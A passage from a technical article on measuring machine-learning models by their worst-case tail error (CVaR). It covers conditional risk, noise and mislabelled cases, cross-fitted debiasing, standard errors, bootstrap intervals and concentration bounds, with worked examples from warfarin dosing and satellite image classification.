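If all users have the same true accuracy, w is 0 and every adjusted score equals that accuracy, 0.70. If true accuracy instead varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each still supplies 20 examples, sampling accounts for most of the observed variation. In that case w is about 0.19, and a user with an observed accuracy of 0.55 gets an adjusted score of 0.67.

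This is a better guess for a typical user with that result, but it can hide a serious failure. A user whose true and observed accuracy are both 0.40 gets an adjusted score of 0.64. Shrinkage also narrows the whole distribution too much. If true accuracies are roughly normal, the real 10th percentile is 0.64, whereas the raw scores give 0.55 and the adjusted scores give 0.67. A better way to estimate the percentile is to subtract the sampling variance from the observed variance and use the remainder as the variance of true accuracy. This requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which matters most in the tail.

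### Named groups and unnamed tails

The argument for named groups is that someone can act on the result. In one example from Koh and colleagues, an FMoW model was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa, and the dataset has far fewer images from Africa. These figures show a developer where to collect more data, and an outsider can check a year later whether the gap has narrowed. A fixed list of groups also lets an institution promise particular people a minimum standard, which it can't do for "the worst tenth of cases" because the members of that tenth change with each model.

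The same measure can be applied to devices and to named groups. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues treated people with and without a doctorate as two "devices" in an income dataset. Compared with ordinary training, q-FFL raised accuracy for people with a doctorate from 69.9% to 74.1% and lowered average accuracy from 83.2% to 82.6%.

Measuring error separately for each group on a list can miss a failure that occurs only where groups overlap. Suppose a population is divided equally among young urban, young rural, old urban and old rural people. A classifier has an error rate of 1% for young urban and old rural people and 21% for young rural and old urban people. The error rate is then 11% for the young, the old, the urban and the rural alike, although half the population has 21 times the error rate of the other half.

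Adding every combination to the list soon brings back the small-group problem. The eight identities in CivilComments have 256 combinations, many of which would contain few comments or none. An evaluator can compromise between a fixed list and a tail over single examples by searching over subpopulations defined by a few chosen attributes.

Taking the tail over examples doesn't require a list of groups, because it bounds the average error of every large enough group, including overlaps between groups that nobody thought to check. But the bound can be very loose. With one hard case per user, model B's worst-10% error over examples is 8.2, while every user's MSE is 1.0. A gap that large could come from a group missing from the list, hard cases spread thinly across all users, or outcomes that no model could have predicted.

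## How can hard cases be told apart from noisy ones?

Even a perfect model has a worst tenth of cases, because outcomes vary in ways that no model could predict from its inputs. This variation is called *irreducible noise*. Under squared error, the best possible model predicts the average outcome for each input, so its errors are all noise. Its worst-10% MSE is the average squared noise in the tenth of cases where the noise was largest in magnitude.

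### The tail of a perfect model

Suppose the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed) with a standard deviation of 1, so the perfect model's MSE is 1. The worst tenth of cases have errors above 1.645 or below −1.645. Write φ(z) for the height of the normal curve at z. Because z²φ(z) equals φ(z) plus the slope of −zφ(z), the cases beyond a cutoff c on either side contribute this much to the MSE:

(share of cases beyond c) + 2cφ(c) = 0.1 + 2 × 1.645 × 0.1031 = 0.439

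Dividing by 0.1 gives a worst-10% MSE of 4.39, or 4.39 times the MSE.

Laplace noise has a sharper peak and longer tails. Its absolute errors follow an exponential distribution with some mean b, and its MSE is 2b². A share e^(−t/b) of the absolute errors exceed t, so the worst tenth begins at t = b × ln 10 = 2.303b. An exponential distribution has the same shape beyond any cutoff, so an absolute error in the tail is t plus another exponential amount with mean b. The mean square in the tail is therefore

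t² + 2tb + 2b² = (5.30 + 4.61 + 2) × b² = 11.91b²

which is 5.95 times the MSE. The same methods give the ratio of tail MSE to overall MSE at other tail sizes. The table includes uniform noise, which has no long tail at all.

| Noise | Worst 20% | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.85 | 2.97 |
| Gaussian | 3.25 | 4.39 | 5.58 | 8.45 |
| Laplace | 3.90 | 5.95 | 8.48 | 16.2 |

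These baselines help interpret a tail score, but they can't separate a good model from a bad one. A ratio of 6 could come from a perfect model with Laplace noise or a flawed one with Gaussian noise, and the shape of the noise is rarely known. A flaw can even lower the ratio. Adding 2 to every prediction of the perfect model with Gaussian noise raises its MSE from 1 to 5 and its worst-10% MSE from 4.39 to 14.3, but lowers the ratio of worst-10% MSE to MSE from 4.39 to 2.9.

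### Uneven noise and wrong test labels

Noise often varies between inputs. Suppose it is Gaussian everywhere, with a standard deviation of 3 for a tenth of inputs and 1 for the rest. A model that predicts the correct mean for every input then has an MSE of 1.8 and a worst-10% MSE of 11.1, a ratio of 6.1. The noisy inputs account for about half of the cases in the tail and three quarters of its error. A developer who mistook this tail error for a weakness of the model might collect more examples of those inputs, which could not improve its predictions because they are already correct on average.

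Wrong labels in the test set have a stronger effect. If 1% of the recorded outcomes are off by 10, the same perfect model with an MSE of 1 has an average squared error of 101 on those cases. Its overall MSE doubles to 2.0, while its worst-10% MSE rises from 4.39 to 14.2, and the mislabelled cases account for 71% of the error in the tail. When mislabelled cases all fall in the tail, they have ten times as much weight in worst-10% error as in the mean.

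If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier has an apparent error rate of 5%. Its worst-10% error is 50% and its worst-5% error is 100%, because the worst 5% of examples are all labelling mistakes.

Re-checking the labels in the tail takes little work, because the tail is a small part of the test set. But correcting only those labels biases the score in the model's favour, because it removes label errors that counted against the model and leaves wrong labels that agree with wrong predictions. When comparing models, an evaluator should apply the same corrected labels to all of them and also check a random sample of labels from outside the tails.

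### Averaging the loss before taking the tail

Noise in individual losses largely cancels out when an evaluator averages over many similar cases. Conditional risk is the average loss over all cases with the same attributes, Z. Duchi and colleagues train models to minimise the tail of this quantity, and Li and colleagues use it to evaluate finished models. The evaluator replaces each case's loss with the conditional risk for its attributes, then averages the worst α fraction as usual.

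The table compares the two tails for the perfect model, the two complications above and one flawed model. It assumes that Z identifies the special tenth of inputs, if there is one, and that wrong labels are equally common in every kind of case.

| Model and data | MSE | Worst-10% MSE, single cases | Worst-10% conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, even noise | 1.0 | 4.39 | 1.0 |
| Perfect model, 1% of labels off by 10 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 2.0 |
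| Perfect model, a tenth of inputs noisier | 1.8 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| Predictions off by 2 on a tenth of inputs, even noise | 1.4 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

When the tail is computed from single cases, the flawed model's tail is only 1.5 times as high as the perfect model's and less than half as high as the tail that wrong labels produce. When it is computed from conditional risk, the flawed model's tail is five times as high as the perfect model's. Wrong labels still double the result, but only because they double the average for everyone.

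The tail error of conditional risk is never higher than that of single losses. Suppose two equally common cases of the same kind have losses of 0 and 10. Above a threshold of 4, their excesses are 0 and 6, which average 3. Their average loss, 5, has an excess of only 1. For any threshold, the excess of an average is at most the average of the excesses. Rockafellar and Uryasev's function F(η) is therefore never higher for conditional risk than for single losses, so its minimum, the tail error, isn't either. The dual form leads to the same conclusion, because fewer target populations are available when they are chosen by Z alone. The two tail errors are equal if the attributes fully determine the loss.

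Duchi and colleagues' simulated regression shows that the tail of single losses and the tail of conditional risk can select different cases. The fitted line is right on average for the 85% of cases with noisy outcomes and wrong for the other 15%. About three quarters of the worst 15% of single losses come from the noisy group, while about 60% of the cases in the tail of conditional risk come from the smaller group. Training on the worst single losses would therefore focus mostly on noise. Duchi and colleagues note that the line with the most uniform performance is nearly flat and has similar losses in both groups.

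Averaging does not remove uneven noise. In the third row of the table, a perfect model has a worst-10% conditional risk of 9.0, higher than the flawed model's 5.0. For squared error,

conditional risk = (systematic error)² + variance of the noise

so a high value can mean that the model is wrong about a kind of case or that the outcomes are hard to predict. For a patient who receives the wrong dose, the cause may not matter. For a developer, it determines whether a better model could help or only better inputs.

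Repeated measurements can separate hard cases from noisy ones. Suppose the outcome for each input has been measured twice, independently, and the model's errors against the two measurements are e₁ and e₂. Because the noise in one measurement is unrelated to the noise in the other, the average of e₁ × e₂ for a kind of case equals the squared systematic error, without the noise variance. This average would be 0 for every kind of case in the third row and 4 for the special tenth in the fourth. However, this method treats anything missing from the inputs as noise, even if another hospital or survey could record it.

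### How the choice of attributes sets the severity

Adding attributes to Z can raise the tail of conditional risk but never lower it, because finer groups average away less of the variation. The earlier classifier is an example, with an error rate of 1% or 21% depending on the combination of age and place.

| Attributes in Z | Worst-10% conditional risk |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Age | 11% |
| Age and place | 21% |
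| Everything, including the outcome | 100% |

Li and colleagues describe the choice of Z as ranging from a single variable to the most conservative option, the full input and the outcome. With that option, every case is its own kind and the metric is the ordinary tail error. Including the outcome in Z also allows for changes in how common each outcome is, even among people with the same inputs.

A short list of attributes can hide failures, and a long one guards against population changes that may never happen, so the list should reflect which differences between source and target are plausible. Li and colleagues say the tail size should also depend on the amount of data relative to the complexity of Z.

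Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator be more specific by naming some variables whose distribution must stay fixed and others whose distribution may change given the fixed ones. The worst subpopulation must have the same mix of the fixed variables as the full data. This rules out some subpopulations, so the worst-case error is never higher than if both sets of variables could change freely.

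Their example is a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. They wanted to know how it would perform at a hospital whose doctors ordered blood tests differently for the same kinds of patients. When they let all the inputs vary, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution from the actual patients. They therefore fixed age, sex and disease status and let only test ordering change.

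One study estimated a model's worst-case accuracy on 10,000 held-out patients from one hospital and compared the estimate with the model's actual accuracy at a second. Doctors ordered the relevant test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at the second, while the patients were similar in age, sex and disease rate. In the estimated worst case, the ordering rate reached 23% at a tail size of 39%. The estimated accuracy at that tail size roughly matched the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital. The match is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison within a single health network, and choosing the tail size required knowing the second hospital's ordering rate.

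### Estimating a risk that nobody observes

A test set records one loss per case, not the expected loss for cases of that kind. If Z has only a few possible values, the evaluator can estimate the expected loss by averaging the losses for each value. Li and colleagues' method is for attributes such as age or location, where hardly any two cases match exactly.

Collecting several labels for each input is the most direct solution, and Duchi and colleagues call it a "gold standard". It suits tasks in which several people can label the same text or image. Their error bound depends on the number of inputs or the number of labels per input, whichever is smaller, so 10,000 inputs with five labels each get no better guarantee than five such inputs. Too few labels also leave noise in each input's average error, which inflates the tail. For a perfect model with Gaussian noise of equal variance at every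 input, the true worst-10% conditional risk equals the MSE. The measured value would be 4.39 times the MSE with one label per input, 2.36 times with five, 1.62 times with 20 and 1.26 times with 100.

Repeated labels are impossible when each case is a unique event, such as one patient's response to a drug. Li and colleagues instead fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from Z. Their *cross-fitted* procedure uses data that played no part in training the first model:

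1. Divide the data into several equal parts, or folds, and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, fit a regression that predicts the loss from Z. The predictions are the fitted conditional risk.
3. On the same folds, find the threshold that the fitted risk exceeds for a fraction α of cases.
4. On the fold set aside, compute the mean of the worst α fraction of fitted risks.
5. For each case in that fold whose fitted risk reaches the threshold, subtract the fitted risk from the actual loss. Add up these differences, divide by α times the number of cases in the fold, and add the result to the mean from step 4.
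6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the results.

Suppose a fold has 1,000 cases and α is 0.1. The 100 cases with the highest fitted risk have an average fitted risk of 5.0 but an average actual loss of 4.2. If the threshold picks out exactly those 100 cases, the correction is −0.8 and the corrected estimate is 4.2, which is the average actual loss on the cases that the regression identified as worst. If the threshold picks out slightly more or fewer cases, the estimate differs slightly from that average.

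Fitting the regression on one fold and scoring it on another prevents it from learning the noise in the losses of the cases it is scored on. A flexible regression that memorised every loss would reproduce the ordinary tail error, including the noise.

The correction, known as *debiasing*, keeps errors in the fitted risk from passing directly into the estimate. The fitted risk then affects the estimate mainly through which cases it selects, and selection mistakes are most likely near the threshold, where swapping one case for another barely changes the average. Li and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n cases even if the fitted risk's error shrinks more slowly, as long as the latter shrinks faster than 1/∛n. For a million cases, these rates are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

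A poor regression will usually make the model under test look safer than it is. If the regression learned nothing and picked a tenth of cases at random, the corrected estimate would be the overall mean loss. No tenth chosen using Z has a higher expected loss than the true worst tenth, so the estimate can only be too low, apart from sampling error and small errors in the threshold. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that many machine learning methods smooth their predictions, which can hide a small region with high loss, and that this matters most when the tail is small. A low estimate of the tail of conditional risk is therefore convincing only if the regression can find high-loss regions of the size that matters.

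### A dispute over debiasing

Subbaswamy and colleagues also fit the conditional risk, use separate folds and add a correction for the actual losses. The main difference is that Li and colleagues find the threshold by minimising F(η) again on the held-out fold, which amounts to sorting its fitted risks, while Subbaswamy and colleagues use the threshold fitted on the other folds. They need a fitted threshold because it can differ for each value of any variables that must stay fixed.

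Li and colleagues object that this makes the threshold a second estimate that needs its own correction. They argue that the rival estimator "does not appear debiased" and that its proof contains errors. For example, they note that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the result of an optimisation, although the rival formula contains none.

This property is called *Neyman orthogonality*, which means that small errors in the fitted quantities have no first-order effect on the expected estimate. In the appendix to their paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues calculate that the first-order effect of an error in the threshold is zero at the true threshold. The slope of F supports this step, because it is zero where the share of cases above the threshold is exactly α.

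The second-order effect is also small. Suppose the conditional risk follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the fitted risk is exactly right. The true threshold for the worst tenth is 2.303 and the tail error is 3.303. Setting the threshold 0.1 too high or too low raises the estimate by only about 0.005, to 3.308. If the fitted risk is also wrong, some cases end up on the wrong side of the threshold, but only those whose true risk is close to it. The resulting error is again roughly proportional to the square of the error in the fit, provided that conditional risks don't cluster at the threshold.

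This reasoning suggests that the rival estimator is debiased, even if Li and colleagues are right that its authors cited the wrong theorem. It doesn't verify every step of the published proof. When no variables are held fixed, the two estimators should give nearly the same answer on a large test set, so the choice between them matters less than how well the risk is fitted.

The 2021 paper predates this criticism, which appears in a version of Li and colleagues' paper that came after the conference version. The 2021 paper's three authors have since continued this line of work with researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses the related problem of finding groups of patients for whom a medical model may underperform.

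When Z has only a few possible values, many cases have the same conditional risk, so the threshold in both methods can fall on a tie. Subbaswamy and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random amount to each fitted risk. If this amount is at most ε, the worst-case risk changes by at most ε.

### Warfarin dosing

Li and colleagues applied their metric to warfarin dosing. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors traditionally find it by trial and error. The data cover 4,788 patients and include demographics, genetic markers, medication history and existing conditions. In 2009, an international consortium reported that a linear model predicted doses better on average than several more complicated ones. Li and colleagues tested whether this model was as good for the patients whose doses it predicted worst.

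Li and colleagues compared linear regression, ridge regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, and Z contained every input. The linear model's tail loss closely matched that of the others at all tail sizes, down to 5%. They conclude that the simplest model is a reasonable choice, but warn that all four did much worse in the tail, with losses of up to six times the average at a tail size of 5%, as cited earlier.

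A ratio of six would be unremarkable for single cases, since a perfect model with Gaussian noise has a ratio of 5.58 at that tail size. But for conditional risk, noise of the same size for every patient would give a ratio of 1. If the fitted risk is accurate, some kinds of patient therefore have much larger expected errors than others.

The large errors in the tail could come from the models or from the patients. The four models have similar tails, which is some evidence that the patients are the cause. A curved relationship between inputs and dose, for instance, should hurt the linear model more than the tree-based ones, while uneven noise or a missing important input would affect all four. But the tails could also be similar because 5% of the dataset is only about 240 patients, which may be too few for any of the models to learn what sets them apart.

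### Choosing a model for satellite images

Li and colleagues' other main experiment tests whether tail error on old data predicts which model will do best on new data. It uses FMoW, a satellite image dataset from the WILDS benchmark, in which a classifier assigns each image to one of 62 types of building or land use. The old images date from 2002 to 2013 and the new ones from 2016 to 2018.

The experiment compares four classifiers. Three were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Two of these, DenseNet ERM and DenseNet IRM, share a network design, but IRM adds a penalty for relying on image features whose best use differs between domains. The third, DPN-68, has a different design. The fourth classifier, CLIP WiSE-FT, starts from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. It averages the weights of the original CLIP and a version trained further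 on FMoW, with the original counting for 60%.

On the source data, DenseNet IRM had the lowest mean log loss. Li and colleagues then estimated the tail of conditional risk, where Z was each image's location, region, year and cloud cover. CLIP had a much lower tail risk than the other three models, and the gap widened as the tail size shrank. Adding the correct category to Z made the tail risk much higher for every model, but CLIP's was still the lowest. Results on the later images confirmed that CLIP was the better choice.

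| Model | Source accuracy | Source log loss | Later accuracy | Later log loss | Later accuracy, Africa | Later log loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

Someone who chose by average source loss would have picked DenseNet IRM, whose log loss on later African images was 4.46, compared with 3.08 for CLIP.

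But CLIP ranked below DenseNet IRM on average loss only because of the test setup. Before any adjustment, CLIP's average loss on the source data was 1.6, the lowest of the four models. Li and colleagues then changed its *temperature*, a number that divides a classifier's scores before the classifier turns them into probabilities, until its average loss matched the worst of the other three. They wanted to see whether the tail could reveal CLIP's robustness when the average gave it no advantage. The experiment shows that the tail can separate models with similar averages, but not that choosing by average loss would have been a mistake in practice, because CLIP also had the lowest unadjusted average.

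The adjustment may also explain part of CLIP's lead in the tail, since confidence strongly affects the tail of log loss. CLIP's accuracy is 18 percentage points lower on later African images than on all later images (38% against 56%), yet its log loss is only 0.24 higher. DenseNet ERM's accuracy drops by 20 points, and its log loss is 1.91 higher. This suggests that the adjustment made CLIP's probabilities more cautious, which limits the loss on any one mistake. The other three models seem to be overconfident in Africa. They were right on nearly a third of the images, but their log losses are all higher than the 4.13 (ln 62) that would result from giving all 62 categories the same probability.

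Accuracy is a fairer comparison, because changing the temperature doesn't affect which category a classifier ranks first. CLIP still had the highest accuracy on later images, by 3 points overall and 5 points in Africa. A stricter test of the tail metric would calibrate all four models on the source data before comparing their tails.

The main comparison also has only four models, so picking one at random would have found the best a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted risk does not always estimate tail losses accurately. Their appendix gives the satellite results in the notation of the uncorrected estimate, so it is unclear whether the published curves include the correction for errors in the fit.

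## How reliable is a tail estimate from a finite test set?

Only 100 of 1,000 test cases are in the worst tenth, so worst-10% error varies more from one random test set to another than the MSE does. For a large test set,

standard error of the tail error = (standard deviation of the excess) ÷ (α√n)

where the excess is defined as before, with the loss quantile as the threshold. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) shows that the estimate is approximately normal with this spread. The formula treats the quantile as known, although the evaluator has to estimate it. This makes little difference because Rockafellar and Uryasev's function F(η) is flat at its minimum, so a small error in η barely changes its value.

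For a perfect model with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the squared errors have a quantile of 2.71 at α = 0.1, and the excess has a standard deviation of 0.75. With 1,000 test cases, the worst-10% MSE is 4.39 with a standard error of 0.75 ÷ (0.1 × √1,000) = 0.24, and the overall MSE is 1.00 with a standard error of 0.045. The tail estimate's standard error is about five times as large, but as a percentage of the estimate it is only slightly larger (5.4% against 4.5%).

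Treating the worst 100 losses as an ordinary sample and dividing their standard deviation by √100 gives a standard error of only 0.175. That calculation ignores the variation in how many cases land beyond the true quantile. The full variance is

(variance of losses within the tail + (1 − α) × (tail error − quantile)²) ÷ (αn)

which here is (3.06 + 2.56) ÷ 100. For the earlier test set of 25 losses, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 on a worst-10% error of 6.8. With only 2.5 cases in the tail, even that is a rough guide.

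### Heavier tails and infinite variance

Longer-tailed noise makes the estimate less certain, especially for small tail fractions. The table gives the true tail error and the standard error of its estimate for a perfect model tested on 1,000 cases, with noise of variance 1.

| Cases averaged | Number of cases | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1.00 ± 0.045 | 1.00 ± 0.071 |
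| Worst 10% | 100 | 4.39 ± 0.24 | 5.95 ± 0.54 |
| Worst 5% | 50 | 5.58 ± 0.35 | 8.48 ± 0.91 |
| Worst 1% | 10 | 8.45 ± 0.82 | 16.2 ± 2.8 |

For some loss distributions, the standard error doesn't exist. If the share of losses above x falls in proportion to x^(−1/γ) for large x, γ is called the *tail index*, and a higher γ means a heavier tail. *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) notes that CVaR is finite when γ < 1, but the normal approximation needs a finite variance, which requires γ < 1/2. Squaring an error doubles its tail index. If errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy-tailed noise, absolute errors have γ = 1/3 and squared errors have γ = 2/3, so the usual standard error is valid for worst-10% absolute error but not for worst-10% MSE.

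The software gives no warning of this, because the losses in any test set have a finite standard deviation. One sign of the problem is that one or two cases account for much of the total loss in the tail.

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a preprint from February 2026, analyses losses like these. It assumes that losses are non-negative and that the average of loss^(1+λ) is finite for some λ between 0 and 1, which allows infinite variance. The error of the estimate then shrinks in proportion to

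(1/α) × n^(−λ/(1+λ))

As λ approaches 1, the rate approaches 1/√n, where halving the error takes four times as much data. At λ = 0.5 it takes eight times as much, and at λ = 0.25 it takes 32 times as much. The paper also proves that no training method can achieve a faster rate across all distributions that meet the assumption. Estimating the threshold adds further error, which depends on how many losses lie near the quantile.

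The stated bound for the plain estimate grows only with the logarithm of the required confidence level, which seems too optimistic. A single enormous loss can make the plain estimate badly wrong, and under heavy tails the probability that the test set contains such a loss falls slowly as the set grows. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) proves its heavy-tail bound for an estimator that truncates large losses, and uses the plain estimator only for lighter tails. The 2026 rates therefore describe the typical error better than they describe how often very large errors occur.

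### How one case can change the ranking

Adding x to a loss in the tail adds x ÷ (αn) to the tail error, ten times its effect on the mean when α = 0.1. Suppose two models have worst-10% errors of 5.0 and 5.5 on 1,000 cases. If one more test case has a loss of 100 for the first model and 5 for the second, the first model's error rises to about 6.0 and the ranking reverses.

The 2026 preprint proves that larger test sets don't reliably remove this problem. It constructs a heavy-tailed distribution and two models, one of which has the lower true tail error. Even so, the probability that adding or removing one case changes which model looks best is at least a constant times

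n^(−λ) ÷ (log n)²

At λ = 0.5, increasing the test set from 1,000 to 100,000 cases lowers this by a factor of only about 28. The losses in the construction change with the size of the test set, and the constant may be tiny, so the result shows that such reversals are possible but not how often they happen in practice.

As a remedy, the paper proposes a truncated median-of-means estimator. It divides the data into blocks, caps extreme losses, estimates the average excess in each block and takes the median, then minimises over the threshold as usual. A few corrupted labels can distort only a few blocks. But the method can't distinguish a large loss caused by a corrupted label from a real severe error, so an evaluator who uses it should also inspect the largest losses individually.

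### Why the plain estimate is too low on average

At any fixed threshold η, the test-set value of F(η) is right on average. But the estimate uses the threshold that gives the lowest value on that test set. This minimum can't exceed the test-set value at the true quantile and is usually a little below it, so the estimate is too low on average.

Ten losses spread uniformly between 0 and 1 show the effect. The true worst-10% error is 0.95. The estimate from ten cases is the largest loss, which averages 10/11, or 0.91. For larger test sets with a smooth loss distribution, the bias is approximately

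−(1 − α) ÷ (2n × density of losses at the quantile)

For squared Gaussian errors, that is −0.07 with 100 cases and −0.007 with 1,000, small next to standard errors of 0.75 and 0.24.

The bias is larger when the quantile falls in a gap between losses. In model B's source domain, exactly a tenth of cases are hard. A random sample of 100 with 12 hard cases would still have a worst-10% error of 8.2, but a sample with eight would have an error of 6.6. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, and it averages about 7.25. The loss quantile is even less stable here, jumping from 0.2 to 8.2 if the sample contains 11 hard cases instead of ten.

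Setting the threshold in advance from other data removes nearly all of the bias. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) shows that the average loss above a fixed threshold is biased low only because some samples contain no case above it. If a tenth of all cases lie above the threshold, this happens in about 7% of samples of 25 cases and almost never in samples of 100. This average estimates the tail error only if the threshold is the true quantile.

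### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the test set as the population. The evaluator draws n cases from it at random, with replacement, and computes worst-10% error on the resample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval.

The evaluator should sort each resample separately, because different cases fall into its worst tenth. Picking the worst 100 cases once and resampling only those gives an interval that is too narrow. In the Gaussian example, the estimated standard error would be 0.175 instead of 0.24. If each user or hospital supplies many cases, those cases are not independent, so the evaluator should resample whole users or hospitals.

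The bootstrap can also correct the bias. On average, resampled tail errors are lower than the test set's tail error, for the same reason that the test set's tail error is lower than the true value. The gap between the resampled errors and the test set's error therefore estimates the bias. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) describes a 2016 method by Bignozzi and Tsanakas that adds such an estimate back to the measured risk.

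However, no resample can contain a loss larger than the largest in the test set. For the 25 losses, the upper end of the interval can't exceed 9, and 36% of resamples leave out the loss of 9. When the loss variance is infinite, the ordinary bootstrap fails even for large test sets.

### Why unbounded losses rule out a guaranteed ceiling

Suppose one case in 5,000 has a loss of 5,000. Those cases add 10 to the true worst-10% error, but 82% of test sets with 1,000 cases contain none of them. Such a test set can't be distinguished from one drawn from a population without the rare cases. This would still be true if the rare loss were 5 million, which would add 10,000 to the true error. So no method can give a finite 95% upper bound that holds for every possible loss distribution.

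*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives bounds for the loss quantile that need no assumption about the tail, while its bounds for CVaR require a light tail. Squared Gaussian errors have a light enough tail, but squared Laplace errors don't.

If losses have a known maximum b, a guaranteed ceiling is possible. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, give one that holds for any distribution below b. With 95% confidence, the share of the population with losses at or below any given value is at most √(ln 20 ÷ 2n) lower than the test set suggests. For 1,000 cases that margin is 3.9 percentage points. In the worst case, 3.9% of the population has a loss of b, and the rest of the tail consists of the 6.1% of test cases with the highest losses. On a typical test set with Gaussian noise, this gives

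upper bound on worst-10% MSE ≈ 0.39b + 3.2

The bound is 12.9 if the maximum squared error is 25 and 41.9 if it is 100, while the true value is near 4.4. The original paper stated that the bound does not depend on the maximum loss. Thomas (2020) corrected "maximum" to "minimum" in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*.

A lower bound on the tail error can be computed without knowing the largest possible loss. The evaluator discards the worst 3.9% of test cases and averages the next 10%, which gives about 3.0 in the Gaussian example. Without assuming a maximum loss, the evaluator can therefore use a test set to show that a model's tail error is high, but not that it is low.

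When losses have no natural maximum, an evaluator can cap them and bound the tail of the capped losses. This guarantee covers only the capped metric and does not limit how far the original losses can exceed the cap.

### Tighter bounds

The Thomas and Learned-Miller bound is loose partly because it allows the same 3.9-point margin across the whole distribution, although the data support a narrower margin at the top. With 95% confidence, no more than 0.3% of the population has a loss above the largest of 1,000 observed losses.

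In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) use narrower margins in the tail. They compute a limit for each position in the sorted list of losses, so that all the limits hold at once with the chosen confidence. They assume the worst arrangement the limits allow between observed losses, and assign the maximum possible loss to any cases beyond the largest observed one. The resulting curve bounds the tail error at every tail size.

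They also developed a version that ignores positions too low to affect the tail, leaving more precision for the rest. In a test on MS-COCO, where a model lists the objects in a photograph and the loss can't exceed 1, this version guaranteed a worst-10% loss of at most 0.419. The guarantee was 0.453 without ignoring the low positions, and 0.971 for a version with a uniform margin. The actual tail loss was about 0.21, so even the best guarantee was about twice the actual loss.

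*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap further by bounding the tail error of a future batch of cases instead of the whole population. The n observed losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If the future cases come from the same population and no losses are tied, every possible set of bin counts for m future cases is equally likely. With two observed losses and two future cases, there are six such sets, so the probability that both future losses exceed both observed losses is one in six. The method simulates many sets of counts, gives each future case the highest loss in its bin and takes a high percentile of the resulting tail errors as the bound. The top bin ends at the maximum possible loss, so this method also requires losses to have a maximum.

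Shi and colleagues used 200 cases to set a threshold for each model's predictions and checked the tail loss on 500 others, repeating this 1,000 times for each of three tasks. The earlier bounds, including those of Snell and colleagues, kept the tail loss within its limit every time, which indicates that they were looser than needed. A method that relies on large-sample theory kept it within the limit only about 84% of the time, which Shi and colleagues count as a failure. Their own method did so 93% to 96% of the time. On MS-COCO, it also reduced the average number of objects the model had to list from 6.8 to 3.3, because a looser bound forces the model to include more doubtful objects.

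### Comparing two models

To find which model has the smaller worst errors, an evaluator should score each model on its own worst tenth of cases, because those losses determine the upper bound on its error under shift. The two tails may contain different cases, but the comparison can still be paired. In each bootstrap resample, the evaluator draws the same cases for both models, sorts each model's losses separately and records the difference between the two tail errors. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.24 and the models' excesses have a correlation of 0.8. The difference then has a standard error of about 0.15, compared with 0.34 if each model were scored on a separate, independent test set.

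A fixed hard set instead shows which model does better on particular cases. The comparison is biased if the choice of cases depends on only one model's errors. Suppose models J and K are equally good, each with Gaussian errors of variance 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. On the tenth of cases where J does worst, J has an MSE of 4.39 and K has an MSE of 3.17. K looks 28% better only because the evaluator selected cases where J's errors happened to be large. Choosing K's worst cases would give J the same advantage. If the errors were independent, the other model's MSE on the selected cases would be 1.00.

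This bias can arise when a team collects the failures of its current model into a "hard" test set and uses it to judge a replacement. The replacement will probably look better even if it is no better overall. An evaluator can avoid this by selecting cases based on attributes recorded beforehand, or by using a third model outside the comparison to select them. The third model shouldn't be closely related to either model being compared, since it would probably make similar mistakes.

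Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tested car path-planning models on 151 difficult driving scenes. When they ranked scenes by distance from an expert driver's path, the worst tenths of two planners overlapped by 56.2%. The overlap was 25% when they ranked scenes by a score derived from human ratings instead. Each worst tenth contains about 15 scenes, so these percentages are based on very little data.

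Sun and colleagues argue that a good measure of difficulty should pick out the same scenes for different planners, and they attribute the low overlap partly to noisy ratings. The low overlap could also mean that the planners fail in different places, which an evaluator would want to know. The measure Sun and colleagues prefer, whether a planner's path adds a danger that the expert's path avoids, gave an overlap of 73%. But it flagged 65% of scenes for one planner and 51% for the other, and sets that large would overlap heavily by chance.

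### Choosing α before seeing the results

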